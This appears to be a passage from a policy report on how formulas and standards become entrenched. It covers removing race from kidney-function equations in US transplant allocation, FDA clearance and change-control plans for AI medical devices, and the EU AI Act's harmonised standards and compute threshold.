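For kidneys, waiting time matters much more, and it depends partly on the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex. A healthy adult under 60 has an eGFR above 90 mL/min. An adult on the transplant list starts to build up waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 mL/min or when regular dialysis begins, whichever comes first.

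In 1999, researchers added an adjustment for Black patients to a widely used equation for estimating kidney function (eGFR). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), they relied on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about differences in creatinine. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* notes that a 2009 equation also had a race term.

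The race term raised a Black patient's estimate by as much as 16%, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022). If a white patient's result was 19, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine could get 22, and only the white patient could start building up waiting time. With a 16% adjustment, a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17 before the adjusted one reached 20. The higher estimates could also delay a diagnosis or a referral to a transplant hospital.

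Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that these patients reached the filtration-rate threshold of 20 significantly sooner when the calculation left out race.

The network's rules set the threshold but did not specify an equation. Hospitals used whatever their laboratories reported, so the race term affected a national ranking even though the network never required it.

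### From the task force to the ban

In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race term, and the later steps followed quickly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Researchers release an equation without race, and the task force recommends it |
| June 27, 2022 | The network's board bans race-based estimates |
| July 27, 2022 | The ban takes effect |
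| December 5, 2022 | The board orders hospitals to correct past waiting times |
| January 5, 2023 | Corrections begin |
| January 3, 2024 | Deadline for hospitals to review their existing lists |

The ban took effect ten months after the new equation came out and one month after the vote. MELD 3.0 went to the same board meeting but took another year to come into use. The ban was probably easier to carry out because it only restricted which estimates hospitals could submit, while MELD 3.0 changed the score for every liver patient aged 12 or older.

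At a single meeting, the board considered proposals to remove race from one calculation and add sex to another. The sex term compensates for a known error that puts women at a disadvantage. The network rejected the race term partly on principle, calling race a social construct and a poor stand-in for genetic differences.

### Giving back lost waiting time

A MELD score comes from recent blood tests, so a new formula corrects everyone's rank at once. But kidney waiting time accumulates over years, and patients already on the list kept their old starting dates after the July 2022 ban.

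*Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) explains how the network corrected waiting times. A hospital had to find an old test on which a Black patient scored above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. If a patient scored 22 and 19 on such a test in December 2020 but only began accruing waiting time when dialysis started in June 2022, the correction adds 18 months. A patient who scored 14 and 11 gets no extra time for that test, because either result would have qualified.

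Some committee members objected to including patients who had qualified through dialysis. They said doctors refer patients of every race too late, and other patients would get no credit for the delay. The correction can count waiting time from before a patient joined the list, which other patients can't get from an early test result alone. Supporters replied that the race term could have caused the late referral. Nobody can determine whether it did for each patient, but requiring a test result that would have qualified the patient without the race term was a reasonable compromise.

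The committees first planned to make the review voluntary because they feared hospitals would object to the work, but they made it compulsory after public comments overwhelmingly favoured a requirement. Many hospitals left the work until late. After six months, only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had confirmed they were finished, according to *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023). By the deadline, all 230 active programmes had done so, and 13,528 patients had received credit for extra waiting time, according to *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024).

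The total had reached 21,119 by June 2025, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues reported by HealthDay (2026). The median gain was 1.7 years, and the corrections added 51,061 years in all.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some had learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier test. Others had probably been tested earlier but had lost the records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of the 274 Black patients one hospital considered eligible, 38% lacked the necessary laboratory records and only 40% got waiting time back. The correction worked best where a laboratory had printed results for both Black and non-Black patients on the same report, as the large national laboratories did.

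The network also had few ways to check the hospitals' work. An early plan would have required hospitals to submit a full list of eligible and ineligible patients, but the new data collection needed another round of public comment. The committees settled for a signed statement so that corrections could start sooner. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out stricter rules that the network's board considered in 2025. Hospitals would need written procedures for confirming a patient's race and searching for old records, and would have to tell each patient the result.

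### Whether Black patients got more transplants

The network's own figures moved in the intended direction. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after it. Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. The share of newly listed Black patients who qualified through dialysis fell from 63% to 52%, which suggests that more of them qualified before their kidneys failed completely.

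Some of the other gains are harder to credit to the ban. Black patients' chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within a year of joining the waiting list rose by 3.2 percentage points, but Asian patients' chance rose just as much. Deaths on the list fell for every group.

Studies that compare Black patients with others over the same months are more convincing. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) analysed 166,099 adults who were on the waiting list in the 14 months before or after corrections began. The transplant rate rose significantly for Black patients but not for similar patients of other races. Death rates did not differ between the two groups.

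Khazanchi and colleagues found an immediate increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, followed by a slow decline that also occurred among other candidates. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with corrected times had received a kidney, though many would have received one anyway.

Moving some candidates up the list doesn't increase the number of kidneys. If the supply had been fixed, the Black candidates' gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other candidates, given that Black patients made up 31% of the study. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change for the others. Li reports that total kidney transplants rose by 11% between the two periods, so growth in supply may have offset a small loss.

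### Whether the equation without race is more accurate

Removing race from the equation turned an overestimate of Black patients' kidney function into an underestimate of about the same size. The developers of the 2021 equation compared both versions with directly measured kidney function. The 2009 equation, which included race, typically gave estimates about 4 mL/min too high for Black patients and nearly right for others. The 2021 equation typically gave estimates about 4 mL/min too low for Black patients and about 4 too high for everyone else.

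The new equation is somewhat less accurate for most patients. Supporters of the new equation can answer that the old equation put all the harm on one group, and that a doctor can't determine a patient's race the way a laboratory measures creatinine. The typical errors were measured in people with healthier kidneys than transplant candidates have, so they may differ near the threshold of 20.

Zelnick and colleagues found that the commonly used estimates matched measured kidney function poorly. This gave the network good reason to prefer an equation that doesn't systematically delay Black patients. But the choice also depends on a judgement about which errors do more harm, and can't be made from the accuracy figures alone.

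Adding a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C, makes estimates of kidney function without race more accurate. The liver committee rejected that test in 2021 because too few hospitals could get it. Kidney programmes may use it, since the network accepts any equation without a race term. They can therefore adopt a better equation without waiting for approval, but they can also pick whichever one brings a patient below 20 first.

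### Fast changes and long waits

The transplant network can change a formula faster than the mortgage industry could change its credit score, because one vote binds every transplant hospital and one computer system ranks all the patients. The mortgage industry had to wait for lenders, insurers and investors to rebuild their own models.

The network also collects national records of listings, transplants and deaths, so researchers can fit a new formula, simulate its effects and check the results afterwards. It checked results again after revising its index of donor kidney quality in October 2024. It ran both versions of the index on the same donors and found that 77% stayed in the same allocation group (OPTN, 2025).

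These advantages did little for children under 12, who have their own liver score, PELD. Cafarella reports that the network had not updated it since adopting it in 2002, although research showed that it understated children's risk of death by as much as 17%. Almost two-thirds of these children were listed with an exception score, which doctors can request when the formula understates a child's need. The exceptions were the kind of patch David described in his work on path dependence. They helped individual children, and probably made it easier to leave the formula unchanged.

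The kidney equation changed quickly after an outside task force recommended a replacement. No rule required the network to look for a replacement earlier, or to respond when the first paper on women's MELD scores appeared. A review every two years, like Florida's, would have given the network about eight chances to act on that paper before 2023, if the reviewers had compared results for women and men.

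## Medical AI devices cleared by the FDA

A transplant formula has only a few coefficients, so a committee can debate each one. An AI model that reads medical scans may have millions, and its maker can change them all at once by retraining it on new data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, therefore has to judge a product that could change within a month.

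The FDA's list of AI devices goes back to 1995. *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (FDA Law Blog) reports that the agency authorised ten in the first ten years and 253 in 2024. The total had reached 1,357 by December 5, 2025, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026), and over 1,600 by September 2026, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology.

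### The 510(k) route

About 96% of AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) route. The maker picks a predicate, a device already legally on sale, and shows that its own device is substantially equivalent to it. Both devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

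A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The FDA then writes requirements for that type of device, and later makers can cite the first device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness directly. Of 691 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, only three went through premarket approval, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*.

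Review is usually faster for a device with a predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median review time of 151 days for 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo among 168 devices from 2024. This gives makers a reason to present a new product as a variation on an old one. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate also determines the product's class and what the maker has to show about safety and effectiveness. A decision about how to test the first device of a type can therefore shape the evidence for later ones.

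### What predicate chains carry forward

Most predicates had a predicate of their own, so clearances form chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traced these chains for AI devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had a direct predicate without any AI. In some haematology and radiology chains, the most recent predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology, and the paper describes these changes as a safety concern.

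The pattern looks similar for the 2024 devices. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates, 50 of which had no AI. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, although the oldest dated from 2006. Only 14 served as predicates for more than one of that year's devices.

These figures don't suggest that one device has become entrenched the way Classic FICO did. A newcomer can even use an established rival's clearance to enter the market more easily. The greater risk is that the standard of comparison gradually falls. Suppose the first device in a chain finds 90% of tumours, and the FDA accepts each successor if it finds at most 2 percentage points fewer than its predicate. The fifth successor could find only 80%, although each step looked harmless. The chain studies don't show that this has happened, but comparing each device only with its predicate could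 not rule it out.

Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have affected a device's AI, but this offers limited reassurance. A recall usually follows a fault that somebody noticed, and any one hospital may not notice that a model misses slightly more tumours than its predecessor.

Clearance also provides little evidence of benefit to patients. Lunde found that only 34 of the 1,357 authorised devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and that researchers had tested just three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* points out that clearance doesn't even establish that two current devices give comparable results.

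### Why makers froze their models

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. It can make smaller changes without one if it documents them. Retraining a model often counts as a significant change because it can alter the result for any patient.

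The median review in 2024 took 151 days, so a company that retrained its model every three months would finish a new version before the FDA had decided on the last one. Some reviews are much quicker, and the fastest that year took 23 days, but each submission also costs money to prepare. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes the same problem in Europe, where makers often sell a model that no longer changes because of the cost of another assessment.

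Models are frozen partly for safety. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that a model that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Certified encryption software is tied to an exact version for much the same reason. But unlike encryption software, which does the same calculation wherever it runs, a medical model can be more or less accurate depending on the patients and equipment around it.

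### Performance drift after clearance

Performance drift is a change in a model's accuracy as patients, medical practice or measuring equipment change. For example, a new scanner may produce images unlike those in the training data, so the model misses more cases.

Drift can also occur when the model is as accurate as before on both sick and healthy patients, because the mix of patients changes. Suppose it finds 90% of people with a disease and rules out the disease in 90% of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, the model raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so half are correct. If the hospital starts scanning healthier people and only 50 in 1,000 have the disease, there are 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 32% are correct, and doctors may start to ignore them.

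There is little public evidence on how much cleared devices have drifted. Few have a prospective trial, and many lack a public baseline. Almarie and colleagues found that the FDA's summaries gave both sensitivity (the share of real cases a device finds) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly rules out) for only 29% of the 2024 devices. Without those figures, a hospital that measures its own results can't tell whether the device has become worse. Only 15.5% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients, so a hospital can't easily tell whether those patients resembled its own.

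In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. The guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect drift once a device is in use, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

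### Approving changes in advance

Monitoring can reveal drift, but the maker must also be able to correct it. In 2019, the FDA proposed a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and the agency approves them with the device. Congress gave the idea a specific legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. A maker needs no new submission for a change that follows an approved plan. The EU AI Act makes a similar exception for changes defined at the first assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

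The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024), divides a plan into three parts.

In the first part, the maker lists each planned modification and how often it expects to make it. It also states whether software or people will apply the update, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends that makers limit the list to a small number of specific changes they can test. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

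The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. The maker compares each new version with both the latest version and the original device. The comparison with the original prevents the slow decline that a chain of predicates could allow. If a new version fails, the maker doesn't release it and records the failure.

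The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It also covers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all.

The FDA's August 2025 revision, which has the same title, keeps these three parts. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the revision also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

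### A chest X-ray model and new scanners

Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays with signs of a collapsed lung so that radiologists read those X-rays first. The FDA cleared it for two brands of X-ray machine, and it found 90% of cases on them. Under the company's plan, the company may retrain the model for other brands that meet a stated image quality.

Before releasing an update, the company must test it on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. On each new brand, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 85%. The plan also limits false alarms and requires the company to repeat the tests on the original two brands. Three radiologists must agree on which test patients had a collapsed lung.

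| What the company wants to do | What it may do under the plan |
|---|---|
| Add brand C, after the model found 364 of 400 cases and passed the other tests | Release the update without asking the FDA |
| Add brand D, after the model found 45 of 50 cases | Nothing yet, because the update failed the test |
| Add brand E, after a test in which one radiologist judged the cases instead of three | Probably apply for a new clearance, because it broke its own protocol |
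| Read CT scans as well as X-rays | Apply for a new clearance |
| Flag lung tumours on the same X-rays | Apply for a new clearance, however accurate the model is |
| Send the results directly to patients | Apply for a new clearance |
| Move a button on the screen without affecting safety | Make the change and record it, with or without a plan |

The FDA's guidance treats similar hypothetical cases the same way. Brand D failed even though the model found 90% of the cases, the same share as on the original machines. With only 50 cases, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 80%, compared with about 88% for Brand C's 400 cases. Hospitals with uncommon scanners may therefore wait longest for an update, because the company has few patients to test it on.

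### What one real update had to prove

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version, which IMVARIA developed under that plan. The second version adds another AI model with a different architecture and takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version.

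Both versions assessed the same 300 patients. The new one found the disease in 37 of the 83 people who had it and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217. The old one found it in 34 and correctly ruled it out in 188. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations but describes the improvements as modest.

The plan allowed the update to perform somewhat worse than the first version. The update had to meet the targets set for the first version, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and show that neither figure was more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version's. The first version found 41% of cases, so with enough test patients, an update that found only 32% could still have passed on sensitivity, even though it would have missed more than a fifth of the cases the first version caught.

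Testing the versions on the same patients made the comparison fair, but the patients' records came from collections assembled between 2005 and 2018, so the test provides little evidence about scanners that hospitals have bought since. If a company tests every update on the same patients, its developers can learn what works on those patients, which is a form of gaming even if unintentional. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

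### Whether the FDA approves changes it has not seen

The FDA approved a plan specifying a type of change to Fibresolve and a test for it before the agency could see how the second version performed. Under the guidance, a maker must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted, but keeps it in its own records. The agency no longer checks the results before patients are exposed to the new version. It can seize a device whose maker broke the plan, but only after it discovers the violation.

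This is a reasonable trade for narrow changes. If a company adds a scanner and the pass mark is strict, an FDA reviewer would probably learn little more from seeing the results beforehand. The case is weaker for a new architecture with new inputs and a 10-point margin, because the update's safety then depends heavily on whether the test was demanding enough.

Under the plan, a maker may keep changing the model but generally needs a new submission to change the test protocol. The guidance sets no expiry date for either, so an old protocol could become a poor guide to current performance, as Europe's car test did. The guidance recommends that makers explain how they will replace old data, but doesn't require it. The FDA could reduce the risk by requiring makers to include recent patients in every test and publish every result. At present it recommends that labels summarise a device's performance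 after an update.

Improvements made under a plan don't automatically raise the standard for competitors. By law, a new device has to match its predicate as it was before any changes under the plan. If updates raise a model's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, a competitor that cites it as a predicate still has to match only the 90%. Likewise, a model that gets worse doesn't lower the standard. The improved version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

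### Why few makers use the plans

Almarie and colleagues found plans in the summaries of 28 of the 168 devices they studied from 2024, or 16.7%. For 2025, IntuitionLabs, a vendor that credits the consultancy Innolitics, reports plans for 10.2% of 295 devices, or about 30. The share for all 253 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 could be as low as 11%, if none of the devices missing from the study had a plan. The figures therefore don't clearly show a decline, but they show no sign of rapid growth either, even though the final guidance was in force throughout 2025.

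In a 2026 research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most makers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), and called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Almarie and colleagues suspect that makers are unsure what the FDA expects. Makers also have to predict their changes when they first apply, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that this is often impossible for the most innovative devices. For example, a company can foresee that hospitals will buy new scanners, but not which architecture researchers will invent in three years.

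### Generative AI and the FDA's plans in 2026

Prediction is even harder for generative AI, which can write a different answer each time and respond to questions its maker never considered. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The agency said these devices may carry risks that other AI devices don't. Taylor reports that it also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in its 2027 fiscal year.

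A pilot may already go further than change control plans, which let a maker update a device after the FDA has reviewed the original. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that the government is letting makers of some medical AI offer it to patients first and prove its safety later. Under such a pilot, even the first version would reach patients before FDA review. This could produce the real-world performance evidence that most cleared devices lack, but only if makers have to collect it and the FDA is willing to withdraw a device that fails.

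## The EU AI Act's standards, certificates and compute threshold

The FDA examines most AI medical devices before companies can sell them. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of most high-risk AI systems will check their own products, and the standards they follow will largely determine what they check. The Act became law in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027. By the end of October 2026 the EU had endorsed only one standard for these systems, so nobody can yet tell whether its standards will become entrenched, though the Act's text shows where pressure towards entrenchment will come from.

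The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit decisions, exams and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system that performs a safety function in such a product is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety check.

### How a system gains approval

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and logs, inform its customers, allow human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The articles don't specify how accurate the system must be. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which means written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.

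The company may meet these requirements in its own way or follow a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards organisations, write these standards at the European Commission's request. Each standard has an annex that links its clauses to the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check the links (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). National members comment on the draft and normally hold a final vote. The Commission then reviews the text again and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

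The standard has no special legal force until that citation. After that, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The company must then assess its system under Article 43, which sets different routes for different products.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other Annex III uses | The maker |
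| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise an outside body |
| Medical devices and other Annex I products | Whoever the product law names, often an outside body |

The hiring company can therefore assess itself, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the product in an EU database. A maker that instead uses an outside assessor, called a notified body, receives a certificate.

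Following the standard shifts the burden of proof for the maker of a biometric system and also lets it avoid the cost and delay of an outside assessment. The 2026 version of Article 43(3) sets a similar condition for products whose own laws allow self-assessment. A company with an equally good method of its own does not get this exemption. It resembles the lower capital requirements that US banks once received for holding highly rated bonds, because it depends on using the endorsed method rather than on how safe the product is.

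### One finished standard and many drafts

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the first standard, EN 18286, was adopted on July 12, 2026 and cited on October 14, 41 months after the Commission's request.

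The drafts below carry the prefix "pr". Their dates come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and, for the other two, from the entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* in iTeh Standards' commercial catalogue.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited on October 14, 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Out for national comment in May 2026 |
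| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Out for comment on May 7, 2026, publication planned for January 12, 2027 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment on May 28, 2026, publication planned for May 30, 2027 |
| Training data, accuracy and robustness (Articles 10 and 15) | Several drafts | In development as of October 2026 |

EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its work, whereas the European Commission's request ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. The standard therefore changes less than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims when it says "This standard changes everything". A maker could not yet point to a cited standard to show that its system was accurate or secure, although Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published and 35 unfinished documents, including a standard on the competence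 of AI ethicists.

The planned dates leave little room for delay. The logging draft went out for comment more than 15 months after its due date, and the cybersecurity draft more than eight months late. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on time and the Commission cites it three months later, as it did with EN 18286, makers will have about three months to apply it before the first duties begin.

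These delays led the EU to postpone the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for Annex I products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the late appointment of national authorities.

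CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), members skip the final vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result. The drafting committee, JTC 21, saves their comments for the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first comes out. This is a sensible way to get an imperfect standard into use. But makers will build their procedures around the first version, and by the time the second is ready, they may have good reason to defend faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

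### Provisions that preserve old models and provisions that loosen them

The Act contains both kinds. Of the articles in this list, only Articles 40, 97 and 111(2) changed in 2026. The addition to Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards that cover the Act and product laws together.

| Provision | Article | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption for systems that follow a cited standard | 40 | Preserves the standard |
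| Exemption for systems already on the market | 111(2) | Preserves old systems |
| New assessment after a substantial modification | 43(4) | Preserves the assessed version |
| Certificates that last at most four years (Annex III) or five (Annex I) | 44 | Loosens, but only where an outside body issues a certificate |
| No new assessment for changes foreseen at the first one | 43(4) | Loosens |
| Scheduled reviews of the Act | 112 | Loosens slightly |
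| The Commission's power to amend parts of the Act | 97 | Loosens for the parts it covers |

The presumption matters most when a standard falls behind the research. Suppose a standard describes one test for bias against older applicants, and researchers then find a test that catches more cases. The hiring company is allowed to use the new test, but it would have to persuade an authority that its method is good enough, so it will probably keep running the old test and may not add the new one. Article 8 requires makers to take account of the state of the art, which gives an authority grounds to challenge an outdated method, but the authority would still have to overcome the presumption first.

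The exemption for existing systems could preserve old AI for longer than any standard. If a company launches an Annex III system on December 1, 2027, the high-risk requirements don't apply until it significantly changes the design, while an identical product launched a day later must meet them all. According to the preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, one lawful sale before the deadline is enough to cover later copies of the same type and model. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even if a change would make the product safer. The EU gave them 16 more months to do this when it postponed the start date for Annex III systems.

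Two things limit this effect. AI products age quickly, so a company that never changed its software would probably lose customers. Systems intended for public authorities must also comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same, though private employers' hiring software has no such deadline.

After December 2027, a company that substantially modifies an assessed system must repeat the assessment. The cost is modest if the maker assesses its own system and higher if it needs an outside body. As under the FDA's predetermined change control plans, changes that the maker planned for in the first assessment are exempt. The hiring company could therefore retrain its model on a documented schedule, but it would need a new assessment if it added unplanned video interviews that affected compliance.

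The Act's certificates expire, as Florida's approvals of hurricane models do. But most Annex III systems never receive a certificate. Their makers instead sign a declaration, which must be kept up to date but doesn't expire. Expiry, the Act's clearest safeguard against entrenchment, therefore doesn't apply to most of the uses in Annex III.

The scheduled reviews cover the Act more than the standards. The Commission must check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and report on the whole Act by August 2, 2029 and every four years after that. CEN and CENELEC review each of their standards at least every five years, which is a long time in AI.

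The Commission can act sooner under Article 97, which gives it powers to add high-risk uses, require outside assessment for more of them and change the compute threshold. These powers last until 2029 and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object. When the Commission makes a change, Parliament and the member states have three months to block it, or six if they ask for more time. The Commission can't use these powers to rewrite Articles 9 to 15. If a cited standard proves inadequate, the Commission can withdraw the citation under the EU's general law on standards, but makers would then lose their presumption until a replacement arrived.

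### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The maker of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

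A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which puts it just over the line. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach the threshold in 29 days.

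Lawmakers chose training compute because a company can calculate it before training a model, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. Larger training runs had also tended to produce more capable models. When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the Commission said it captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

A fixed compute threshold falls behind the frontier as developers train larger models. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025, and developers have released many more large models since. The Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that barely passes 10^25 today may be far from having them. Its maker can argue this to the Commission under Article 52, but must do so separately for each model.

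The threshold misses some models that are more capable than GPT-4 was. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that needed 10^25 operations in August 2024 would need only about 2 × 10^24 by December 2026, a fifth of the threshold. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. A company could train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, too few to trigger the presumption, let it reason for an hour on each hard problem, and get better results than a model above the threshold that answers at once.

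The Commission can fill such gaps by designating a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 51(3) also requires it to adjust the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission does not appear to have used this power, and the 2026 amendment left the threshold unchanged.

The 10^25 threshold would be easy to replace, because each developer could compare its own total with a new figure in minutes, without rebuilding software or learning a new scale. If it stays in place for years, the cause will be institutional inertia or disagreement about who should be covered, rather than the difficulty of switching. A higher figure would release the makers of older and smaller models from costly duties, while a lower one would extend those duties to efficient newcomers. The threshold works tolerably well as a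 first filter as long as the Commission is willing to designate the models that the threshold misses.

### How the code of practice changes

The Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Developers can instead follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, that covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They can use their adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, or else they must show compliance in another way. European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard.

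The code is easier to revise than the law or a harmonised standard. Article 56(8) tasks the Commission's AI Office with encouraging reviews and updates, particularly as standards emerge, but sets no deadline. The Commission must also monitor whether the code achieves its aims and publish its view of whether the code is adequate. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act and make it valid across the EU. Such approval would have made later changes slower.

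Guidance can also change how companies apply the code without changing its text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for serious risks. It distinguishes people who oversee risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and provide assurance, and it adds a detailed checklist. This helps companies that were unsure what the code required. But companies could keep ticking off the checklist long after better ways of managing risk are known, because nothing obliges the AI Office to revisit the code by a particular date.

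### Too slow, or too close to industry

The missed deadlines support the first complaint about standards bodies, though AI is also unusually hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, that its makers often don't control all its data, and that small changes in the data can sharply reduce its accuracy. A laboratory can't check a result reliably until somebody has defined how much variation is acceptable. The Commission has also proposed a new law on European standards to change the general procedure. Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group.

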